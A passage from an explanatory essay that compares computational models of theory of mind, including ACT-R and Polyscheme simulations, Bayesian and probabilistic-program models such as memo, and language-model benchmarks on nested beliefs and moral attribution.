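In *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (2010), Hiatt and Trafton tried to match children's scores with a model in ACT-R. The model stores each event in the story of Sally and Anne with a record of who saw it. When an experimenter asks where Sally thinks the marble is, the model first retrieves the true location, because that memory is the most active. A developed model then checks whether Sally knew of this location and, since she did not, selects the most active location that she did know of. The model chooses between stored locations without any simulation.

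The model uses simulation to predict how Sally will act on her belief. In a harder version of the task, a kitten moves from one box to another while Sally is away. She wants to put a piece of fish under the box without the kitten. Since she is wrong about where the kitten is, she will put the fish under the box that hides the kitten. To predict this, the model starts a copy of itself, gives it Sally's belief and goal, and lets it decide where to put the fish.

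Hiatt and Trafton had the model learn from rewards and punishments while they gradually raised the chance that it could select between beliefs, from 50% at the age of two to 80% at 44 months and 95% at 68 months. They tested it at ten ages, and age accounted for 51% of the variation in its scores on the standard task, compared with 39% in an analysis of many experiments with children. This percentage measures only how closely scores follow age, so a less noisy model would get a higher one whether or not it resembled children, though Hiatt and Trafton count the higher figure in the model's favour. They also decided how much practice corresponds to a year of life after comparing the model's results with the children's.

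Hiatt and Trafton's model also matches children's results on the kitten task. About 71% of children aged four and three-quarters pass when the experimenter asks where Sally will *first* try to put the fish, and 25% pass without the word "first". The model reproduces this gap because Hiatt and Trafton set the simulation's size to 1 for the question with "first" and 3 for the question without it. At that age, the model can nearly always run a simulation of size 1, but it can run one of size 3 only about a third of the time. They call the choice of 3 ad hoc and say they would need more data to distinguish their settings from others that fit.

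Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, did not adjust any settings to the data. Their model learns about another agent by watching it move around a grid of 11 by 11 squares towards one of four coloured objects. It stores the agent's moves in its own memory, as if they were its own past experience, in units made up of a situation, an action and an outcome. A memory's activation depends on how recently and how often the event occurred:

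A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5) + noise

Here t is the present time, and the sum is over the past times t′ when the event occurred. An event one step ago adds 1 to the sum, and an event four steps ago adds 1/2. The model then weights each remembered outcome by its chance of being recalled and predicts the action with the best expected outcome.

When the preferred object was close, the model predicted the agent's first step correctly 55% of the time and its final choice 60% of the time. When a distracting object was much closer, these figures fell to 34% and 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Nguyen and Gonzalez found no statistically significant difference between the model and 198 human observers, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the two agree. The observers also answered questions about false beliefs, nested beliefs and taking another's perspective. Their scores on these questions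 did not correlate with their success in the grid, so the grid task may not require much theory of mind.

The same paper includes a false-belief test, with simulated agents only. An agent that likes the blue object has to visit a star first, and the objects may change places before it returns. The agent sees the change if it happens within two squares. The model correctly predicted that an agent that had not seen the change would return to the blue object's old location. But its training data showed how often agents returned after changes at different distances, so it could succeed by learning that agents go back after distant changes. When the model was shown agents that moved at random, and so seldom went back, it predicted what agents that had seen the change would do.

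One result does fit the idea of simulation. When the change was visible, the model was better at predicting agents that learned the way it did than agents that used a different learning method. Minds like its own should be easiest for a simulator to predict. Nguyen and Gonzalez offer the simpler explanation that agents with the model's learning method performed better in the first place.

### When someone else's belief affects one's own action

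If the simulator holds other people's beliefs in the same format as its own, those beliefs might affect what it does. In an experiment by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues, adults pressed a key as soon as they detected a ball behind a screen. A character had watched the ball and then left the scene, and the ball sometimes moved while the character was away. The character's beliefs were irrelevant to the task, but participants were slow only when neither they nor the character had reason to expect the ball there.

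*Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection* (Bello, 2011) reproduces this pattern in Polyscheme with rules for action that don't specify which world they apply to. The model presses the key early if the ball is behind the screen in either its own world or the character's. If the ball is behind the screen in neither world, the model marks its location as unknown, adds an unnamed place, and uses extra processing cycles on the possibility that the ball is there.

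The model's cycle counts correlate with reaction times at 0.94, 0.69 and 0.97 in three experiments, but each correlation uses four conditions and rough estimates of the times, and Bello says he was not seeking a quantitative fit. In the third experiment, a pile of boxes replaced the character throughout. Bello says the cycle counts were lower there, but the printed counts are higher (343 and 419, against 300 to 330 in the second experiment), and two of the four seem to be swapped. The human finding is also in doubt. In 2015 Jonathan Phillips and colleagues traced the adults' reaction times to the timing of an attention check, so the effect may have nothing to do with beliefs.

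A person who always followed this rule would go to the drawer for the key because Ben thinks it is there, even if she had just put it in her pocket. Bello agrees that such a mechanism would not always be useful, but suggests that it helps in conversation, where speakers have to build on what they think their listeners have accepted. Outside such cases, the modeller needs to restrict rules for action to the model's own world, much as an ACT-R modeller needs rules that check whose belief a chunk represents.

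### Worlds inside worlds

Test sentence (a), "Ben believes the key is in the drawer", requires one imagined world. For sentence (b), the simulator opens a world for Ann and then, as Ann, opens one for Ben. Suppose the key is really in Cara's pocket, Ann thinks it is on the hook, and she thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer. The worlds are then:

- the real world, with the key in Cara's pocket
- Ann's world, with the key on the hook
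- Ben's world inside Ann's, with the key in the drawer

The simulator opens a separate world for Ben's actual beliefs directly from the real one. The inner world, which holds Ann's picture of Ben's beliefs, takes its facts from Ann's world by default, so her mistakes carry over unless she has reason to think he knows better. People usually attribute beliefs this way. Adding another level of belief requires one more world but no new rules. Bello and his 2007 co-authors consider this an advantage over networks of probabilities, which they say would have to be copied in full for each level.

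Bello and Guarini always use the real world as the parent, so nesting worlds extends their mechanism and requires two precautions. In Ann's world, the simulator is Ann. If this statement carried over into the inner world, where the simulator is Ben, Ann and Ben would become the same person, so the modeller has to exempt the statement from the default. The simulation also needs a stopping condition. The 2007 model opens a world as soon as it recognises an agent. If it also did so inside imagined worlds, Ann's world would contain Ben, whose world would contain Ann, and so on without end.

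### Simulating someone who does not know

Sentence (c) is harder because an imagined situation tends to be definite. If Ann knows that Dan took the key, the simulator creates a world in which Dan took it. But if she knows only that some colleague took it, the simulated world has to include a particular colleague who did, and any choice attributes to Ann a belief she doesn't have.

Bello and Guarini's version of Polyscheme fills gaps in a simulated world from its parent world, so a modeller cannot represent Ann's ignorance by leaving the culprit's identity blank. If the simulator knows that Dan is the culprit, the system will copy that fact into Ann's world as soon as the question comes up. The modeller has to enter "unknown" there and make sure that the system treats it as an answer rather than another gap. Polyscheme has such a value, and Bello uses it for the missing ball.

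Marking each colleague as unknown still loses the fact that Ann knows one of them did it. The modeller can restore this by adding an unnamed person who took the key and leaving open whether that person is Dan, Eve or Finn, as Bello does with the unnamed place. The imagined Ann can then look for the culprit. But an "unknown" mark is as ambiguous as an empty slot in an ACT-R chunk, because it can record either Ann's ignorance ("Ann doesn't know whether the door is locked") or the simulator's own ("I don't know what Ann thinks about the door").

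The alternative is to use several worlds for one person:

| Thought | Worlds for Ann |
|---|---|
| Ann knows that Dan took the key | One world, in which Dan took it |
| Ann knows that someone took it, but not who | One group of three worlds, with a different culprit in each |
| Ann knows who took it, but the simulator does not | Three rival groups of one world each |

This keeps the cases separate, but the simulator can no longer just run its reasoning in each world and collect the results. In the world where Dan is guilty, the imagined Ann confronts Dan, and in the other two she confronts Eve or Finn. She doesn't ask who did it in any of them, although an ignorant Ann would. To predict her question, the simulator has to reason about all three worlds at once and detect that the culprit differs between them. Logicians define knowledge in a very similar way, using possible worlds.

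The number of worlds also grows quickly. If Ann has no idea which of ten visitors have left, representing what she knows takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds. A simulator who doesn't know how much Ann knows has to consider every possible group of those worlds, and the number of groups has 309 digits. Ten marks for "unknown" would take up almost no room, but they cannot record that at least one of the ten is still in the building. A simulator has to choose between a compact format that loses connections between facts and a much larger one that keeps them. A practical system would probably use marks most of the time and create separate worlds only for the few possibilities that matter to a decision.

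Polyscheme has less trouble with the word "every" than ACT-R or Soar. Its rules can specify a world, so a modeller can write one that applies only in Cara's world: if x is a visitor, then x has left. The rule then acts as Cara's general belief, and the system can draw conclusions from it as she would. But suppose Vera, a visitor Cara has never heard of, is still in the gallery. By default Vera carries over into Cara's world, where the rule implies that Vera has left. The simulator then attributes to Cara a belief about Vera in particular, which Cara doesn't have. The modeller can prevent this by keeping people Cara doesn't know about out of her world. It is less clear how the system could learn a rule like Cara's by itself, for example by watching her switch off the lights.

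### What someone ought to do

To form the thought in sentence (d), the simulator starts in Ann's world and supposes that Ben knows of Cara's mistake. It creates a world for Ben, in which a visitor is still in the gallery, and within that a world for Cara, in which nobody is there. Then it works out what to do from Ben's position. If it decides to warn Cara, it has reached the right verdict without any operator for obligation.

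The verdict is right only if the simulator keeps Ann's standards while using Ben's information. Suppose Ann knows that Ben is lazy. To predict what he will do, she has to include his laziness, and she then imagines him going home without warning Cara. To judge what he ought to do, she has to leave his laziness out. People can make both judgements and blame Ben because the two differ. A simulator can do the same by running the scene twice. The rules of the calculus do not allow this, because they make every agent carry out the duties he knows he has. But the simulator has to keep track of which run is the prediction and which is the moral judgement, and it has to store the second result under some label such as "ought". Ann can also remember tomorrow that Ben had a duty to warn Cara, after she has stopped imagining the scene.

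In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) propose taking the standards for the moral run from the concepts that ordinary people use. They argue that a machine that makes moral judgements needs some notion of free will, of a person and of responsibility. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these and show no sign of doing so. Bello and Bringsjord also doubt that a machine could always do the right thing by some general ethical theory and still explain itself in terms that people would understand. They therefore ask machine ethicists to make their theories consistent with the evidence on how people judge, and to study how everyday moral concepts depend on the architecture of the mind.

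As a test case, they modelled people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They added to the 2007 simulation model a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in time, in space or socially. They hypothesise that people's answers differ largely because of how simulating other minds interacts with the way people organise their concepts. They describe the results as initial, and conclude from them that researchers can learn more about cognitive architecture from studies of everyday moral concepts, and can use a model of the architecture to help interpret those studies.

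Bringsjord, a leading advocate of quantified modal logic, co-wrote a paper that builds on a simulation model. The two approaches can be combined, with simulation supplying quick predictions and a logic handling what simulation cannot leave undecided. The proposal about everyday concepts also has a drawback. A machine that shared the concept of intention held by Knobe's readers would be easy for them to understand, but it would also classify the chairman's harm as intentional and his help as unintentional, even if that difference is a mistake.

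## The case for probabilistic programs that model other minds

A simulator who does not know whether Dan, Eve or Finn took the key has to imagine several possible worlds at once. Researchers around Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology give each possibility a probability, an approach known as Bayesian theory of mind. Some of them now argue that the formats of earlier models, including their own, cannot express how people think about one another. They want to solve this problem with a programming language for minds instead of a logic of proof.

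### From an action back to a belief

The approach relies on Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability before the observation times the probability of that observation if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose Cara has moved the museum key from the drawer to the hook, and Ann does not know whether Ben has heard. Ben knows that the drawer also holds stamps. Ann thinks he might want the key or the stamps, and might believe the key is in the drawer or on the hook, so she starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. She expects him to act in line with his belief and desire nine times out of ten. She then sees him open the drawer, leave the stamps and walk to the hook.

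| Ben wants | He first thinks the key is | Chance he opens the drawer | Probability after he opens it | Chance he then goes to the hook | Probability after he goes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key | in the drawer | 0.9 | 32% | 0.9 | 75% |
| the key | on the hook | 0.1 | 4% | 0.9 | 8% |
| stamps | in the drawer | 0.9 | 32% | 0.1 | 8% |
| stamps | on the hook | 0.9 | 32% | 0.1 | 8% |

For the first row, 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The four products add up to 0.7, so the first row's probability is 0.225 / 0.7, or 32%. Repeating the calculation for Ben's second move raises it to 75%. Ann is now fairly confident that Ben wanted the key and had a false belief about where it was. She knows nothing about what he has seen or heard, so she could not have derived his belief from his perceptions, as the deontic cognitive event calculus derives Sally's belief from Sally's perceptions.

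### The food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared this kind of inference with human judgement. In the study's cartoons, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. A building hides a second parking spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. In one cartoon he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected the Mexican truck, although it never appears.

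For a single action, the model's rule is:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the observer's starting probability for the student's initial belief B₀, his desires D and the situation S. The others are the chance that he sees P in that situation, the chance that this changes his belief to B₁, and the chance that he then takes action A. B stands for both beliefs, each of which is a set of probabilities for what the hidden spot contains. The student usually takes the best action but sometimes slips, and the researchers fitted the rate of slips to people's answers.

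In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw a person's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts stood. They knew which carts he preferred, but either of his two favourites might be closed. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the average human answer.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
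|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The hidden carts provide the best evidence, because Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for that task. Its success with beliefs in the first experiment is weaker evidence, since simple movement cues did about as well. The high figure for desires comes from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, the model did not predict the small differences in people's ratings.

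The beliefs in these experiments are all about where food is, so they are about as complex as test sentence (a), "Ben believes the key is in the drawer". Baker and colleagues leave open whether such models can cover richer thoughts. Their example is Harold, who finds the morning star beautiful, but less so than the evening star and far less so than Julie wants him to find her. Both stars are Venus, so Harold's thought has an intensional context as well as a nested one.

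### Why one network cannot cover every case

A Bayesian network is a diagram with nodes for uncertain quantities and arrows for the influences between them. In 2006 Noah Goodman and colleagues used two networks to model how children come to understand false beliefs. The first has four nodes, and its agent acts on the true state of the world. The second adds a fifth node for the agent's belief.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such network can be a complete theory of mind. Its nodes are fixed, like the list of dogs in the kennel, so a network for Ann and Ben cannot represent Cara. A modeller can draw a larger network, but someone who understands minds can think about any number of people without a new diagram for each group.

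Depth, or inference about another person's inference, causes more trouble. Suppose Ann decides where to look for Ben tomorrow by inferring his habits from where he went today. To predict where she will look, an observer has to represent her inference within their own. Chandra and colleagues hold that a network cannot do this. A modeller could work out Ann's inference beforehand and enter the results in a node's table, but the network would then contain only her conclusions, not her reasoning. Rules that generate networks of different sizes solve the problem of numbers but not of depth. This argument about expressiveness comes from outside the logicist camp and does not rely on modal logic.

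Probabilistic programs remove both limits. They make random choices, and a modeller can infer which choices explain an observation. *Church* (2012) presents a general language for writing these programs, in which any expression can contain another, so a program about Ann can contain a program about Ben. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) applies this idea to a chase through a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines the routes of a runner, who imagines the chaser's routes and tries to stay out of sight.

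### The language memo

*A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a specialised language to help researchers write such models and run them faster. The 2026 paper makes the bolder claim that memo is itself a model of an adult's theory of mind. Memo's main statements are "chooses", for an action; "wants", for a goal; "knows", which gives an agent the true value of something; and "thinks", which contains a smaller program describing the world as the agent sees it. Another statement, "observes", changes an agent's beliefs to fit new evidence.

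One of Chandra and colleagues' examples concerns a woman who looks for a friend in a bar. In a museum version, Ann wants to have lunch with Ben, who will eat either in the kitchen or in the café:

```
ann: thinks[
  ben: chooses(place in Places,
               wpp=exp(quality(place) - distance(place)))
]
ann: chooses(place in Places,
             wpp=exp(E[10 if place == ben.place else 0]))
```

Here "wpp" means "with probability proportional to", "exp" turns a value into a positive weight, and "E" takes an average over whatever Ann is unsure about.

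1. Let the kitchen have quality 2 and distance 1, and the café quality 3 and distance 3. The values for Ben are then 1 and 0.
2. The weights are e¹ and e⁰, so Ann thinks he will choose the kitchen with a probability of 73%.
3. Meeting him is worth 10 to her, so the kitchen has an expected value of 7.3 and the café 2.7.
4. She chooses the kitchen 99% of the time. If she is right about how Ben chooses, they meet in about 73% of cases.

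In the last line of the program, "ben.place" refers to where Ann thinks Ben is. If she is wrong, she acts on that mistaken belief. A second "thinks" block inside the first would describe what Ann thinks Ben believes about her, and the blocks can be nested to any depth.

Chandra and colleagues argue that memo's theory of mind lies in what it forbids, not in what it can compute, since a programmer could write all its models in Python or Church. Suppose a programmer forgets the "E" and makes Ann's choice depend directly on where Ben is. The memo compiler, which checks programs before they run, reports an error. In WebPPL, another general probabilistic language, the obvious way of writing the model has this same fault, because it treats both choices as random quantities and favours the combinations in which they match. With the numbers above, Ann and Ben would then meet 99.995% of the time, as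 if she could read his mind.

This answers the charge against cognitive architectures better than the appeal to programming did. A modeller can build a theorem prover in ACT-R, but could just as easily build one whose rules describe telepaths. In memo, the rules about minds are built into the language, and the modeller supplies the rest. In the food-truck example, ordinary Python functions describe the map and its walls, and memo computes the inferences about the student.

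### A smaller language for a three-year-old

Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" and "observes" to make a reduced language, memo-junior, which they propose as a model of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. In the Smarties task, which resembles the task with Sally's toy, a child finds a pencil in a sweets box. The experimenter asks what a friend waiting outside will expect to find in the box.

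In full memo, the modeller writes in the friend's "thinks" block that the box holds sweets, so the friend guesses sweets. In memo-junior, the closest program uses "knows" to give the friend the true contents, so the friend guesses a pencil. Three-year-olds make the same wrong prediction. Memo-junior keeps "wants", so it can represent a child who sees that an adult prefers broccoli to crackers. Children understand such differences in desire before they understand false beliefs.

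Chandra and colleagues assume, for their example, that young children lack the means to represent false beliefs. Modeling Alan Leslie's rival view, that children have the concept but cannot suppress a default, would require the full language and a habit of writing "knows". That habit is plausible because "knows" is shorter and runs faster. Chandra and colleagues also point out that "knows" occurs 87 times in memo's 24 published example models, against 43 for "thinks". These counts show what is convenient for programmers, and they fit both views equally well. The paper does not test the two languages against new data from children.

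The authors did not design memo as a psychological theory, and they expect other languages to describe adults better. They also leave open whether a theory of mind includes what people know about personality, memory, hunger and social groups, and they have no formal account yet of which languages count as theories of mind.

### The four test sentences

Sentence (a) uses one "thinks" block, and sentence (b), "Ann believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer", uses one nested inside another. The programs can also express degrees of belief, such as Ann being 70% sure of what Ben believes.

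Probabilistic programs work well for the example of the detective who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. The modeller gives the detective several possible owners and makes the owner the killer in each case. The detective is uncertain whether Moe is the killer until she observes that he owns the knife, which rules out the other possibilities. ACT-R would need a special rule for this step.

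Sentence (c) distinguishes knowing that some colleague took the key from knowing who did. The harder version, "Ask Ann, she knows who did it", defeated empty slots and single sets of probabilities. In memo, Ben's thought could look like this:

```
ben: thinks[
  office: given(taker in Colleagues, wpp=1),
  ann: knows(office.taker)
]
```

"Given" introduces a fact that no agent chooses, in this case who the taker is. Ben considers every colleague equally likely to be the taker, but in each possibility Ann knows who it is. If the "given" line were inside a further "thinks" block for Ann, Ben would believe that she is as uncertain as he is. The position of this line affects the program's meaning in the same way that the position of "some" affects a logical formula's. Chandra and colleagues use the same pattern to model someone who watches a figure jump behind a screen. The watcher cannot see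 whether there is a wall, assumes that the figure knows, and infers a wall from the jump. A separate physics program calculates which jumps would clear the wall.

The program for Ben still needs a list of colleagues. If Gus has joined the staff without Ben's knowledge, the modeller can add an entry for "someone else", but this treats everyone Ben has not heard of as one person. The language's guide, *memo*, confirms that distributions in the language must be finite and recommends other languages when the possibilities have no bound. Church has no such restriction, so its programs can leave the number of individuals open. Seaman and colleagues' program draws routes at random from a continuous map instead of working through a list. A probabilistic program therefore does not have to list every possibility, though one that relies on random draws can miss a rare one.

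The modeller can use a count to represent Cara's false belief that every visitor has left. The true number of visitors still inside is 1, and in Cara's "thinks" block it is 0. This represents a general belief without naming any visitor. But if Cara believes only that every visitor who signed the book has left, the modeller has to add a new count. In a quantified logic, the modeller could build the new claim from words the language already has.

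Two related models try to recover this flexibility by adding logical formulas. One, described in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), translates sentences such as "Grace thinks Katie might have eaten the cookie" into a formal language that captures their structure. It then uses probabilities to determine how well each sentence fits the beliefs that a Bayesian model infers from behaviour.

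Sentence (d), "Ann believes that Ben ought to warn Cara if he knows that Cara wrongly believes every visitor has left", causes a different problem. The short grammar that Chandra and colleagues print has no statement for obligations. A modeller could give Ben a desire to warn Cara, but this would only predict what he does. The modeller could instead write a function that returns "duty" under the right conditions and give Ann beliefs about its result. The label "duty" would then get its meaning from the modeller's code, as in ACT-R.

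The word "knows" in (d) is also difficult. Ben may be 99% sure that Cara is mistaken just because she often is, without having checked. A higher or lower probability would not settle whether he knows she is mistaken, and so whether he has the duty.

### A probabilistic model of moral judgement

In 2015 Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added intentions to this family of models to explain how people judge trolley cases. They represent a choice as a diagram of its effects and their values, and count an effect as intended if the agent would have chosen differently without it. A bystander who turns the trolley would still turn it if that did not kill the man on the side track, so he did not intend the death. He would not turn it if that did not save the five, so he did intend the rescue. Someone who pushes a man onto the rails would not push him if his body did not stop the trolley, so he intended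 that effect.

If the diagram has separate nodes for the collision and the death, the pusher in the model would act even if the man were going to survive, so the test supports his excuse that he did not intend the death. Combining the two in one node gives the opposite answer. The closeness problem therefore reappears as a choice about how to draw the diagram.

The same method can estimate motives. Suppose Nora turns a trolley away from her brother, and it kills a stranger. Beforehand, an observer thinks it equally likely that she values every life at 1 or that she values her brother's at 5 and every other life at 1. Let u be the value to her of turning the trolley minus the value of doing nothing, and let the chance that she turns it be eᵘ / (eᵘ + 1).

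| On the main track | Chance she turns it if all lives count equally | Chance she turns it if her brother counts for 5 | Probability that she favours her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 50% (u = 0) | 98% (u = 4) | 66% |
| Her brother and four strangers | 98% (u = 4) | almost 100% (u = 8) | 50% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why an observer might suspect favouritism in the first case and learn almost nothing about it from the second. A learner can also infer from people's choices how they weigh different lives, as in a 2017 model by Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum. But people may not weigh lives as they should, so a model of moral judgement needs a further standard to conclude that Nora did wrong.

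### Probabilities and reasons

Logicists can object that a probability, however accurate, does not justify a verdict. Suppose 100 people visited a museum shop, and the stock count shows that 95 of them stole a postcard. Vera was one of the 100, so there is a 95% chance that she is a thief. Many people would refuse to blame her on this evidence, yet would accept the word of a witness who is right less than 95% of the time. They want evidence that connects Vera herself with the theft. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola demand arguments that others can check step by step for the same reason, because the accused needs to know which step to challenge.

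A defender can point out that the programs offer reasons of a kind. If Ben asks why Ann thinks he wanted the key, she can answer that he ignored the stamps, which raised the probability from 36% to 83%. He can dispute the starting figures or suggest another motive. But this exchange is about the facts, and it would not settle whether Ben had a duty or whether ignorance excused him from it.

The other reply is that a theory of human thought has to explain how people actually judge, and their judgements come in degrees. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) had people evaluate sentences about the beliefs of an agent who was looking for keys to open doors. The Bayesian model matched their answers much better than pure logical deduction. This result is evidence against logics without degrees of belief, but it is weaker evidence against the Rensselaer group's approach,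 because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *Strength Factors* adds degrees of uncertainty to a quantified modal logic.

Averages can also make judgements look more graded than they are. If half of Baker and colleagues' participants had been certain that the student expected the Mexican truck and the other half had been certain that he did not, their average rating would have fallen in the middle of the scale. Researchers would have to compare the model with each person's ratings to find out whether individuals think in degrees. They would learn more about the dispute over reasons if they also asked people to defend a rating to someone who had just offered an excuse.

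## The case for language models and hybrid systems

In logics, cognitive architectures, simulators and probabilistic programs, someone has to design a way to represent other people's beliefs. A large language model has no such designed representation. It is a neural network trained to predict text, and it works with long lists of numbers to which no modeller assigned a meaning. Yet people often get the right answer when they ask one where Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is.

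Defenders of language models can use this against the logicists. If a system needed a designed format with operators and quantifiers to reason about minds, language models should fail wherever the order of "some" and "knows" matters. If they succeed, the argument from expressiveness is too strong, because it rules out something that exists. Current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. They use ordinary language, which they learned from their training text and which can express all four museum sentences.

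### Early successes and altered questions

Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Tomer Ullman then changed small details of the tasks. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that this changed her belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski also used forty newly written tasks, which the models could not have memorised, and that GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

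Newer models handle such changes better, at least in simple cases. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. The model has to give the colour the observer thinks the cup is. Since the story mentions two colours, the model cannot simply copy the only one, and repeating the last one does not work either. Three models with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could not do this reliably, but three with 7 billion could, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes. A broader survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes leading models' performance as brittle when testers change the format.

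### How deep the questions really go

In 2024 Winnie Street and colleagues tested models on questions up to what they called the sixth order, and reported that GPT-4 performed at adult level. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such labels can mislead. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all watch someone put the key in the drawer, and each sees the others watching. "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the key is?" has four levels of belief, but anyone who knows where the key is can answer it.

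Suppose Ann and Ben see the key go into the drawer at nine o'clock, and Ann moves it to the hook at ten while Ben is out. The move at ten determines where Ann thinks the key is, while the event at nine determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is. You et al. go through a question's chain of believers in this way, find the latest event that determines the answer at each stage, and count the distinct events. They call this count the question's effective order, which is two in this example.

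By this measure, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark, have an effective order of four. Street et al. counted the person answering as a level, so their sixth-order questions have at most four levels by the usual count. Those questions had an average effective order of 2. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three levels, the story stated the nested mental state outright. You et al. used a language model to analyse the stories from Street et al., so these figures depend on its accuracy.

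They then built their own test, HopToM, with 1,000 questions whose effective order equals their number of levels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models answered directly. The last row covers only the half of the questions based on prose stories, since the other half use dialogues.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
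| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average with a prompt to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Written reasoning helps. When You and colleagues switched on the models' extended reasoning, average accuracy rose to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth, though the models still got about four in ten of these questions wrong.

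People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot, participants answered 33.3% of them correctly overall and 6.7% at the fourth order, but they scored 41.7% on fourth-order questions that allowed a shortcut. They could not reread the stories while answering, which makes the comparison with the models unfair to them. Still, language models should not be faulted for failing at a depth that most people may not manage.

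The second-order results matter more, because test sentence (b), "Ann believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer", is second-order. The models averaged only 62% on second-order questions, even when prompted to reason step by step. HopToM covers definite beliefs, such as beliefs about where an object is, so it measures nesting without quantifiers. None of its questions tests the difference between knowing that somebody took the key and knowing who did.

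### Blame and motives

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on judgements that depend on mental states. In one story, a general orders a practice strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway, and the soldier under him knows too. The strike injures the workers. The model rates each man's responsibility and blame on a scale from "no" to "high".

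Across 7,639 such questions, the models' answers matched human ratings only in part, and larger models' answers matched more closely. The ratings came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both gave the same answer. This makes the ratings consistent, but two experts may not judge as most people do. The test also uses one label, "foreknowledge", for both people who knew what would happen and people who should have known, so it cannot show whether models distinguish ignorance from careless ignorance. That distinction matters for excuses like Grace's about the powder in the coffee.

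Language models can reach the same verdict as people while attributing different motives. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people who had judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept silent. On a six-point scale, people rated the doctor's character 1.23 points higher when he reported the fraud, and every model also rated him higher. Reporting it did not make people think he was any keener to help others, but it raised the models' ratings of this motive by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected more hostility in a doctor who spoke up, while the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change. The models evidently had some way of representing motives but used it differently from people, a difference that would not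 appear in a comparison of verdicts alone.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a related weakness. Models matched human ratings on 30 moral scenarios but often failed to adjust when researchers changed a few words. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than wrongly convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns alike.

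Irrelevant details can change language models' moral verdicts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), emotional cues reversed up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgements. More capable models were less susceptible, and human annotators showed no such systematic shift. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) likewise reports that negative distractors made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour. That paper links the result to studies in which minor features of a situation also sway people, so the fault may not be unique to machines.

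Some models reproduce the asymmetry that Knobe found with the chairman who harmed or helped the environment. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 similar scenarios to two versions of each of three open models. The versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, while those trained only to predict text showed little of this effect.

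Raimondi and colleagues removed the effect by replacing the later version's internal activity at one critical layer with activity from the earlier version. But that activity also depends on all the preceding layers, so the experiment does not show that the effect arises in a single layer.

### Acting on a belief about someone else

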